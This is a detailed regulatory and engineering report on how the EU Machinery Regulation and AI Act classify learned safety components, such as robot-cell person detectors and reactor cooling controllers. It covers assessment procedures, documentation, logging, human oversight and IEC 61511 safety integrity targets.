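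Industry's main public complaint has been uncertainty. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment asked the Commission to delay the assessment rules for items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after its Guide had settled the interpretation. They did not argue for either reading. They said that disagreement about which products need outside assessment affects early design decisions, because functional safety concerns the deeper layers of a machine's architecture. ETUC replied that nobody knew when the Guide would be ready. The associations dropped the AI request from their updated paper in March 2026 without giving reasons, according to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a notice from IBF Solutions,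 which sells software for CE marking.

The Guide is the Commission's handbook on applying the Regulation. In November 2025 its subgroup on AI had 41 members and planned for three teams to draft texts by 12 January 2026, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025). The Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records that by April the subgroup's leader had written a "base" proposal because of a "wide variety of positions", and that further meetings were planned for June and July. The Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of them on AI. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November, reports that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety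 functions. The Commission still aimed to publish the whole Guide by the end of the year.

A finished chapter, like the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, would influence notified bodies and national authorities without binding them. Commission officials confirmed this to the expert group in April 2025 (European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

The Court of Justice, which would make the final ruling, interprets a law by its wording, context and purpose together, and gives purpose a lot of weight in safety law. It would more likely than not treat an opaque frozen model in a safety function as self-evolving, though the redundancy argument is strong enough to make this uncertain. It would have less reason to treat the fitted line that way.

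For a builder that cannot wait for a ruling, wrongly assuming the broad reading is much cheaper than wrongly assuming the narrow one. A builder that wrongly relies on the narrow reading sells machines without a certificate that the law requires, and an authority may order it to withdraw them. The opposite mistake means paying for an unnecessary examination. That examination also fits poorly with Article 25(4), which prescribes self-assessment for machinery outside Annex I and does not offer a notified body as an extra.

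### What each reading does to the robot cell

The dispute has a limited effect on detectors sold separately, because Part B already lists protective devices that detect people. A frozen detector that falls outside item 5 still falls under Part B, and its maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. At the April 2025 meeting, the chairman of a standards committee asked whether manufacturers would be exempt if delays left such standards incomplete. Officials replied that the law did not allow such an exemption.

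The reading matters most for a frozen detector that a robot builder supplies inside its own cell. Apart from item 6, nothing in Annex I covers an ordinary industrial robot cell.

| Person detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, sold separately | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Item 5: notified body |
| Frozen, built into the cell | Robot builder assesses it alone | Item 6: notified body |
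| Continuing learner, sold separately | Item 5: notified body | Item 5: notified body |
| Continuing learner, built into the cell | Item 6: notified body | Item 6: notified body |

On the narrow reading, the same frozen model needs third-party assessment when a camera company sells it but not when a robot builder installs its own copy, although a person the model failed to detect would suffer the same injury in either case. This result fits poorly with recital 54, where the legislators wanted third-party assessment of self-evolving safety systems whether or not they are sold separately.

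A builder can also buy a detector that a notified body has already assessed. Under the same recital, embedding that detector in a machine does not by itself require a second assessment.

On the narrow reading, the built-in frozen detector would not be high-risk AI, because the AI Act's high-risk category depends on third-party assessment.

### What Annex III requires of learned control systems

Whoever does the assessment has to check the product against the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. Several of these, in wording slightly different from Annex I, concern machinery whose "behaviour or logic" is wholly or partly self-evolving and which can work with more or less independence from people. The phrase does not mention machine learning, and the requirements do not always depend on the system having a safety function. A learned controller that moves a machine's axes can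 therefore come under these requirements without needing a notified body.

The first of them requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise over the machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, as far as these are foreseeable at the time of sale. IBF Solutions quotes this passage as the closest the Regulation comes to defining AI. For a system that keeps learning, the manufacturer has to work out what it may learn and which of the results could hurt someone. The word "intended" limits this duty. It excludes, for example, winter sun blinding a robot cell's camera, which is unintended and does not change the model itself. The manufacturer has to cover such drift in the ordinary part of the risk assessment.

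Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, requires the manufacturer of any control system, whether or not it uses machine learning, to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A system that keeps learning may adapt within those limits, but its manufacturer needs some way to keep it from exceeding them. Simple numerical limits work for a speed or a threshold, but they are much harder to write for the millions of parameters in an image model that detects people, where a small change can make it miss those who are kneeling.

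The same section then sets three further requirements for self-evolving systems.

The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot builder can meet much of this requirement with conventional software that limits the arm's position and speed, whatever a learned controller commands. The requirement adds little for the person detector, which does not plan movement.

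Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. They may be used only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The requirement does not specify how much detail is enough. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces almost 790 million in a year, and many would show identifiable workers. Saving only the moments when the detector slowed the arm would leave out the failures that an investigator would need to see, because the arm does not slow down when the detector misses a person. A more useful compromise would be to store a short entry for every image, with the model's version and confidence, and keep the video itself for a shorter period, though no official guidance confirms that this suffices.

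The Regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. For a model that keeps learning in operation, a sensible minimum is a way to stop the learning and restore an earlier version. For a frozen detector, the correction could be to run the machine at a constantly reduced speed until the supplier delivers a better model. An emergency stop alone would be a weak way to meet the requirement, since it halts the machine without correcting anything.

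Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, applies to all machinery. Connecting another device, on site or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. A learned component's parameters are critical in this sense, because an intruder who replaces the detector's parameter file can make it ignore people without changing any code. A component that continues to learn alters its own installed software in normal operation, so its log has to let an investigator distinguish the model's own changes from an attacker's.

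In November, the expert group endorsed four chapters of the Guide. One covers section 1.1.9 and two related points of section 1.2.1, one on resistance to outside influences and the other on logs of software versions. Manufacturers still have no approved guidance on the three requirements for self-evolving systems.

The ergonomics section, 1.1.6, also requires self-evolving machinery, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. In a robot cell, the communication could be as simple as a light projected on the floor where the arm is about to move.

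### What goes into the technical file

The manufacturer must prepare technical documentation before declaring that the product conforms. For sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, Annex IV requires the documentation to describe, where appropriate, the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and the data and the development, testing and validation processes used.

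This duty applies under either reading of "self-evolving". The robot cell slows down in response to camera data, so its builder has to write the description even if no notified body will ever see it. For the person detector, a useful description would state where the training images came from, which clothing, postures and lighting they contain, how the engineers separated the test images from the training images, and in which conditions the model misses people. The provision does not set a minimum for any of these, so a builder could claim that even a thin file describes the data.

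National authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. Inspectors can read conventional logic to see how the machine decides, but they could not tell from a neural network's code and parameters how the model treats a person behind a pallet. They therefore have to rely more on the description of data and tests.

### The three assessment procedures

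The maker of a Part A product chooses one of three procedures under Article 25(2).

In EU type-examination (module B), the manufacturer applies to a notified body with its technical documentation and a representative specimen. The body examines the design, carries out or commissions tests, and issues a certificate if the type meets the requirements. Under module C, the manufacturer then ensures that every unit it produces matches the approved type. It must also tell the body about changes that may affect compliance. For a frozen detector, the approved type presumably includes a particular set of parameters, so the body may need to examine a retrained version even if the camera and code stay the same.

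Full quality assurance (module H) covers how the company works as well as the product. The notified body assesses the quality system for design, production and testing, and returns for audits. This may suit a company that expects to release retrained models often, provided the body accepts the company's procedures for collecting data and deciding when a model is good enough.

Under unit verification (module G), the notified body examines and tests each individual machine. This would be prohibitively expensive for a mass-produced camera, but it suits a one-off robot cell built for one customer.

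In all three cases the notified body's number follows the CE marking. Harmonised standards can support the evidence but cannot replace the notified body. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machinery* implies that manufacturers need type-examination or unit verification for Annex I products only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards or lack a certified quality system. The point about standards is correct for Part B but not for items 5 and 6.

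### The notified bodies' recommendation sheets

Notified bodies agree on common answers to practical questions. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) contains three relevant answers. The Commission's expert group endorsed all three on 7 November 2025, and the bodies apply them as general guidance.

Sheet 00.513 concerns item 6. The body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. For the robot cell, it would examine the detector and leave the arm's brakes and wiring to the builder. This follows the wording of item 6 and saves money, but the embedded system cannot always be assessed separately from the machine. A detector that takes half a second to report a person may be good enough next to a slow arm but too slow next to a fast one. The body therefore needs the arm's speed and stopping distance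 to judge the detector. Under recital 33, the manufacturer should assess such interactions in any case.

Sheet 00.514 deals with the AI Act. It states, in wording taken from Article 43(3) of the Act, that machinery notified bodies may check high-risk AI systems against the requirements in Section 2. It adds that these bodies must meet four paragraphs on independence and competence in Article 31, but need not become full notified bodies under the Act.

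The sheet predates the amendment of July 2026, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to Section B products. Articles 43 and 31 are not on that list, so the sheet's first two points have lost their direct legal basis. The third is still correct, now for the simpler reason that the AI Act's own assessment procedure no longer applies to these machines. Until the Commission writes matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, a notified body has to assess the robot cell's detector against that regulation's Annex III. The body still needs staff who understand data and training, but no longer because of Article 31.

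Sheet 00.518 deals with the dates of type-examination certificates, which are valid for at most five years from the day of issue. A manufacturer can use one under the new Regulation only from 20 January 2027, so a certificate dated 20 January 2026 gives its holder four usable years. The sheet applies to all products, but a five-year limit also makes some technical sense for a learned detector, because the robot cell is unlikely to look the same after five years. However, five years is far too long an interval for checking drift.

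Many companies hold certificates under the old Directive that remain valid until they expire, but the certified products must still meet any new requirement that applies to them. According to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for cybersecurity, AI safety, or both. For example, a company with a certified presence detector that already contains a trained model could ask a notified body to examine the AI aspects without retesting the housing and electronics.

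### Standards: much activity, little on AI

M/605, the Commission's standardisation request for the Regulation, dates from 20 January 2025 and covers AI safety functions. Officials expected the machinery committees to build on the general standards for the AI Act. They set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for high-priority work and left the request open until 2034. Three months after the request came out, the representative of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, told the expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested that this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

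A year later, reviewers had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements. Officials said they would add restrictions where a standard fell short, and gave AI safety as an example. A restricted standard still gives a presumption of conformity, but only for what it covers, such as the electrical safety of a robot cell. Stakeholders at the April 2026 meeting worried about this partial coverage. The minutes do not name any harmonised standard for a learned safety function.

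Work on cybersecurity standards is further along. The draft standard EN 50742, on protection against corruption, finished its public enquiry in February 2026, and the standards organisations aimed to publish it in October.

The documents that address machine learning in machinery do not fully address the robot cell's problem. *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5:2022*, a technical report on how machine learning affects the risk assessment of machines, excludes safety-related AI such as safety sensors, according to iTeh Standards' summary (2022). It also applies only to systems meant to act within specified limits. IBF Solutions reports that the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment for machinery, incorporates the report's content and covers unintended self-developing behaviour of AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside safety functions but sets no requirements.

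The draft of the new ISO 12100 has also raised a dispute over guards, which affects robot cells. France told the expert group in April 2026 that the draft would permit alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards were impractical, while the Regulation requires physical barriers against certain mechanical hazards. Some members thought that guards should not be the only compliant solution, but the group agreed that the draft needed to be brought closer to the Regulation. A builder that wants to replace a fence with a camera and a trained model should find out whether the law requires the fence, however accurate the model is, before it spends money on training data.

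### Notified bodies and certificates

A notified body can begin this work without harmonised standards. According to ETUC, accreditors check whether a body's procedures reflect the technical state of the art and whether its staff are competent. The body demonstrates its methods on test models and gathers information from manufacturers that use AI.

Designation under the Machinery Regulation does not automatically cover items 5 and 6, because each body is authorised only for particular categories. TÜV Rheinland's *New Machinery Regulation* (2025) announced the company's recognition as a notified body in April 2025. A manufacturer should check which items a body's authorisation covers in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, before it assumes from such an announcement that the body can examine a learned detector.

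Dancert is accredited for item 5. The Danish Technological Institute calls itself one of the few organisations in Europe approved to type-examine machines and safety components with self-evolving behaviour. Its example is a safety camera that detects people in work zones around robots. The institute both examines such products and advises on developing them, so a manufacturer should ask how it keeps the two services apart. It does not name any machine learning product that has already received a certificate.

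## The AI Act: which control components are high-risk, and what is required of them

Whether a machine needs a notified body also helps determine its status under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* AI systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products that need third-party assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, of which the most relevant to industrial control are the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

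### Article 6(1): safety components of regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require third-party assessment under that law.

The UK government has analysed how these conditions apply to machines, because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. In a memorandum included in the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), it concludes that a product outside the Machinery Regulation's Annex I cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). It considers that products in both Part A and Part B of that annex meet the assessment condition, even if the manufacturer of a Part B product follows harmonised standards and so does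 not need a notified body. Recital 20 of the July 2026 amendment supports this reading of Part B. In it, the European Parliament and Council explain that manufacturers of products with high-risk AI may still choose a procedure based on standards, which suggests that this choice does not end the high-risk status.

A frozen person detector inside a robot builder's own cell is therefore high-risk only on the broad reading of the disputed term "self-evolving". A detector that a camera company sells separately is high-risk on both readings, because it is at least a Part B product.

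A learned controller that only moves a machine's axes is usually not high-risk, because items 5 and 6 require a safety function. However, Part B also lists some complete machines, including metalworking presses that a worker loads by hand. If a learned controller sets the speed of such a press and a wrong value could crush the worker's hand, the controller is a safety component because its failure could injure someone. Since the press is a Part B product, the controller is high-risk under any reading of "self-evolving".

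Item 6 covers a machine "in respect only of" its self-evolving safety systems. If a robot cell contains both a detector under item 6 and a learned motion controller that could make the robot hit someone, this wording probably keeps the motion controller from being high-risk as well, because the notified body would never examine it. Arguably, though, the whole cell is a product that needs third-party assessment, which would make the motion controller high-risk too.

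The amendment's new Article 6(1c) excludes from the high-risk test any assessment that a product needs only because of radio interference or similar risks, so a wireless module alone does not make a controller high-risk.

### What moved in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by Section B, the product law itself has to impose the requirements on manufacturers.

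Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Article 6(1) sets out when a system is high-risk, and Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real conditions before sale. Articles 102 to 112 mainly amend other laws or contain transitional and review clauses. The AI Act's fines no longer apply, so a manufacturer that breaks the rules faces national penalties under the Machinery Regulation.

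The Commission must adopt delegated acts to replace the requirements that machinery lost. Delegated acts are rules that the Commission makes under a power in an existing law, and Parliament or the Council can block them. These acts must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

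The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, though the Commission may choose an earlier date. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by two more. To allow for all four months, the Commission would have to send them the text by early April 2028. Manufacturers would then have only four months with a near-final version.

The list omits Article 26, which sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. They must monitor the system's operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers before using it at a workplace. A factory with a high-risk robot cell will not have these duties under the AI Act, and the legislators did not require the Commission to recreate them. Workplace safety law still binds the employer, but it was not written with learned components in mind.

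### Machines sold between January 2027 and August 2028

From 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, a new robot cell must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, and its manufacturer has no further duties for high-risk AI.

The transfer to Section B explains only part of this gap. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules for products would have started in August 2027, so a cell sold that spring would not have been subject to them anyway. The amendment also postponed these rules to August 2028 for products under the laws that stayed in Section A.

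Meanwhile, under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that meets standards written for the AI Act is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems", once the Official Journal has cited those standards. But Annex III has no requirements for that category yet, so the presumption has little effect. A manufacturer might argue that it extends to the existing requirements for self-evolving systems. That argument would be weak for the rule that a machine must stay within its defined movement space, because the AI Act has no equivalent rule. The presumption becomes useful if the delegated acts apply before there are machinery standards on AI.

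A cell sold in June 2028 does not need an upgrade in August, but it is less certain that the builder can keep selling the same model. For systems directly under the AI Act, Article 111(2) exempts further units of a type already on the market, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption does not apply to the Machinery Regulation, so the Commission would have to write a similar one into its delegated acts. Otherwise, a builder could have to change a cell's design partway through its production run.

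### Pressure equipment and explosive atmospheres

The directives on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk AI in those products from 2 August 2028. Chemical plants contain a great deal of both kinds of equipment.

The soft sensor estimates unreacted material in the reactor and triggers a trip. If a company sells the sensor and trip together as a device that keeps the vessel within its pressure limit, the device is a safety accessory under the pressure equipment directive. The directive puts most safety accessories in its highest category, which always requires a notified body. The sensor is then high-risk whether or not its model is frozen, because the directive does not use the term "self-evolving".

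The cooling controller is harder to classify because its status depends on how it is supplied. A manufacturer may supply the vessel, pipework and controller as one assembly whose pressure and volume require assessment by a notified body. The controller is then a component whose failure could burst the vessel, so it is high-risk unless the separate trip is accepted as a reason not to classify it that way. If the plant's owner instead adds a learned controller to a control system that has run for fifteen years, it is doubtful that the controller is a component of any product on the market, so the same software may not be high-risk.

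The AI Act can apply to a plant that trains its own controller, even though the plant has no supplier. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, the definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which includes first using the system itself.

The explosive-atmospheres directive also covers control devices outside the hazardous area if equipment inside it depends on them for explosion safety. For example, a learned component might estimate the surface temperature of a motor near butadiene vapour and cut the power before the motor gets hot enough to ignite the vapour. Whether that device needs a notified body depends mainly on how often an explosive mixture is likely to occur around the motor.

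A pressurised reactor with a stirrer can fall under all three product laws. Legislators moved machinery partly to end an overlap between two sets of rules, but the move created a new boundary within this reactor. The AI Act will govern high-risk AI that protects the vessel, and the Machinery Regulation will govern high-risk AI that protects people from the stirrer, even if both run on the same computer.

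Notified bodies for pressure equipment that want to assess high-risk AI must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They must specify the kinds of AI they can assess, using a new list of codes that separates, for instance, systems that process structured data from systems that learn from their environment. The list has codes for all the Section A laws but none for machinery.

Pressure equipment may still get some relief from AI Act duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify which duties it can limit because a Section A law already gives equal protection. If it uses this power widely, the two regimes could end up similar.

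### Annex III: water, gas, heating and electricity

The other route, listed in the Annex, covers AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, writing after the political agreement in May 2026.

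A system can be high-risk by this route even if it does not require third-party assessment. The provider of a water-network monitor normally checks its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note in the amendment's recital on notified bodies that only the biometric systems in Annex III currently need designated assessors.

Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure. A learned monitor that closes a valve before a main bursts fits this description well, but a learned controller that runs the pumps does not, because the network cannot supply water without pump control. Yet a failure of that controller could burst the same main, and the general definition in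 Article 3(14) includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An article takes precedence over a recital, so a cautious water utility would treat both systems as high-risk. However, a court could still use the recital to narrow the definition, because the recital deals specifically with critical infrastructure.

Most factories and process plants fall outside this route, including the chemical reactor, refineries, paper mills, steelworks and the robot cell. Annex III does not mention oil, hydrogen or wastewater. Because the aim is to protect services that many people depend on, a small district heating plant can have duties that a chemical works with far more dangerous contents does not. The boundary is unclear for a factory that runs its own boilers and sells spare heat to the town, since its boiler protection arguably becomes part of the heating supply once it starts selling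 heat.

It is also unclear how the machinery exemption applies inside a waterworks. The limited list of applicable articles covers systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). If a pump's safety component is also high-risk under Annex III, the provider could claim the exemption, and an authority could respond that the Annex III classification applies independently. The amendment resolves such double classification for Section A products but has no equivalent rule for machinery.

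| Component | Route | Source of the requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector inside a robot cell | Article 6(1), on the broad reading only | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts | By 2 August 2028 |
| Person detector sold separately | Article 6(1) | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts | By 2 August 2028 |
| Estimator and trip sold to protect a pressure vessel | Article 6(1) | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
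| Cooling controller supplied with a pressurised reactor | Article 6(1), if the vessel needs a notified body and the trip does not count | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Cooling controller added to an old plant | Probably none | None specific to high-risk AI | – |
| Pressure monitor in a water network | Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Pure energy scheduler in a factory | None | None specific to high-risk AI | – |

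### Articles 9 to 15 in a control room

The requirements themselves have to suit recruitment software as well as reactors, so control engineers must translate them.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. Much of it resembles an ordinary hazard analysis, and the provider may combine the two. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, which prevents a team from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results. For the cooling controller, the tests could require the temperature to stay within 1 °C of the target in 99% of simulated batches, and never to pass 90 °C after the loss of one cooling pump.

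Article 10 requires data to be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative. For a controller, this means the data must cover start-up, shutdown, cleaning, changes of feed and a jacket with years of mineral deposits. The Act defines training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", which includes the simulated readings and rewards used to train a controller by reinforcement learning. The provider therefore has to justify the simulator. If it models only a clean jacket, the data have a gap, even if it has run millions of batches.

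Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires a year for records of the decisions of self-evolving safety systems. Many plants already store measurements in a database called a historian. To save space, historians often record a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, so the stored data may not be enough to reproduce what a learned controller did. A useful log would contain the exact inputs, the output, the model version and any operator override. One entry per second is nearly 16 million entries in six months, a modest amount for modern storage.

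Article 13 requires instructions describing what the system can do and where it fails, written for the deployer. For the cooling controller, these would include the permitted ranges of feed rate and water temperature, the sensors it depends on, and how often someone must check its performance. A vendor that sells one controller to many plants cannot honestly call it accurate without stating these ranges.

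Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A person detector's accuracy is fairly easy to define, because each test image either contains a person or does not, but a valve position has no single correct label, since several positions may work equally well. Control engineers would do better to report the largest temperature excursion after a specified disturbance and the time the loop needs to recover. To test robustness, they would feed the controller stuck, noisy and missing readings. Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a PID controller that can take over the valve is an obvious backup.

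### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, but control equipment is designed to form feedback loops, in which every valve movement influences the next temperature reading. The rule makes sense only if it refers to loops in which a system's own mistakes become its training data.

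Suppose the robot cell's detector keeps learning and files every image in which it finds nobody as an example of an empty cell. When it misses a kneeling worker, it learns from that image that kneeling workers are background. If m₀ is the share of kneeling workers it misses at first, and each update multiplies that share by g, then after k updates it misses

m = m₀ · gᵏ

With m₀ at 2%, the detector misses more than 13% after twenty updates if g is 1.1, and about 0.2% if g is 0.9. Real learning is less regular, but a developer can still ask whether an error tends to grow or shrink from one update to the next.

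Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the detector's own labels out of its training data, or by checking them against another sensor such as a laser scanner. They can also test each update on a fixed set of images with known answers and reject it if the results get worse. For the reactor, they could halt training whenever two thermometers disagree.

The rule does not clearly cover a frozen model that engineers retrain every few months on data from its own operation, although the same contamination can occur. For such a model, the provider has to rely on the data requirements in Article 10. An engineer who reviews the new version may catch the error, but only if the test data come from outside the model's own log.

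### Human oversight of a loop faster than a person

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it in a safe state. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Article 14 makes human oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and requires the oversight abilities it lists only where they are appropriate and proportionate. Reading it as requiring a person to check each output before it takes effect is therefore too strict. Such a check would rule out learned components in fast control loops. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second, for example, covers 2 metres in the second or so that an attentive person needs to notice a danger and press a button. For such a loop, the article is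 better read as leaving millisecond responses to automatic protection while people supervise over minutes or days.

A supervisor of the robot cell could monitor how often the detector loses track of a person whom a second sensor still detects. The override should let an operator slow the arm when the detector reports an empty cell, but must not let the operator keep it at full speed when the detector reports a person.

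The reactor is slower, but stopping its controller is more difficult. If software freezes the cooling valve at its last position, the reaction can speed up until it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. A stop button that satisfies Article 14 has to hand the valve to a working PID controller or start a shutdown. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether they could switch the controller off had such a fallback, but apparently lacked the authority or confidence to use it. The provider should state in its instructions, before start-up, whether operators may switch the controller off.

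### Slow progress on standards

Providers still have few standards for these requirements. The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. The standards organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

The first AI Act standard to appear was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July as part of a broader suite. The Official Journal published the decision on it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. EN 18286 covers the quality management system under Article 17, or how a company organises its work. It does not specify how representative the reactor's data must be or how to measure a controller's robustness. The other AI Act standards were still in development in October. One of them,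 on cybersecurity, was released as a public draft in July, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

The process has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked for more openness in how these standards are developed. Openness has mattered more for machinery since July because AI Act standards can now support a presumption of conformity with a second law.

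### The dispute over the machinery transfer

The legislators justified the transfer by citing the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. Businesses at UK government roundtables also said the key issue was the complexity of complying with two laws, and the Department for the Economy reports that industry received the amendment well. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, sees a practical benefit because a manufacturer will in principle carry out one conformity assessment where it might have needed two.

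That gain is probably smaller than it sounds. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the assessment of a Section A product already includes the AI requirements, and companies may merge the risk and quality management that the two laws require. Ståhl and Romani make this point for the trade unions, call the transfer unnecessary, and attribute it to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The Commission did not include the transfer in its November 2025 proposal and made no separate impact assessment, so nobody seems to have published an estimate of the savings before Parliament and Council agreed on the transfer.

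The unions mainly fear that the AI Act's safeguards will be weakened when they are carried over into the Machinery Regulation. Legislators answer that the delegated acts must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But the delegated acts must reflect only its "relevant" requirements, and someone has to decide which those are. The UK government expects that this may allow "further streamlining and sector-specific adaptation", which is roughly what the unions fear. EUROGIP thinks the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal, but that nobody yet knew precisely how it would carry over each requirement. They want a timetable with milestones and new rules well before 2028.

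Testing bodies that assess machinery avoid a separate designation under the AI Act, which saves them money but leaves them without a formal way to show that they understand AI. Manufacturers also lose an easy way to compare them.

Ståhl and Romani claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are largely right about data governance and quality management, but they overlook the Regulation's existing rules for self-evolving systems. In their example, a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use. A self-evolving safety system must already keep a year's data on its decisions, but only an authority can demand the data, so their complaint that the driver has no usable record still holds.

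The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, based on conversations with businesses rather than a count. The number depends heavily on whether "self-evolving" covers frozen models, since most models in use are frozen. An ordinary forklift is not in Part B of the machinery list. If its braking model is frozen and "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the brake would not have been high-risk even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

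## Setting the safety target for a process with a learned controller

A plant that adds a learned cooling controller to an old reactor probably has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, but its engineers still have to decide how reliable the reactor's trip must be. IEC 61511 gives them a method for deciding this, and the controller affects the result mainly through how often it will make the trip act.

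### From a hazard to a required SIL

The team starts with the hazard analysis and adds an estimate of how often each cause will occur. It has to consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and must write down its assumptions, including the demand rates it expects.

The company then needs a tolerable frequency for the event, which IEC 61511 does not prescribe. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, some countries set numerical limits, while the United States leaves the decision to operating companies. The podcast's host, Ed Marszal, has worked on the American committee for this standard since 1994. In a worked example by Beedle (2020), a company sets the tolerable frequency of an event that would kill someone on site at 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in a million years.

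Next, the team lists the *protection layers*, which are independent safeguards that can each prevent the harm, such as a relief valve or an operator who responds to an alarm. Each layer has a *PFD*, the average probability that it fails when called on. Most teams combine these figures by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, describe the result as an order-of-magnitude approximation, and the first two of them originated the method. The team multiplies the frequency of the cause by the PFD of every layer. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, a safety function in the safety instrumented system has to close the gap:

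required PFD = tolerable frequency / (demands per year × PFD of the other layers)

The required PFD determines the SIL. The table takes its PFD bands from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs (2024). It takes its values for *PFH*, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), which is identical to the first edition of IEC 61511.

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction | PFH, high demand or continuous |
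|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
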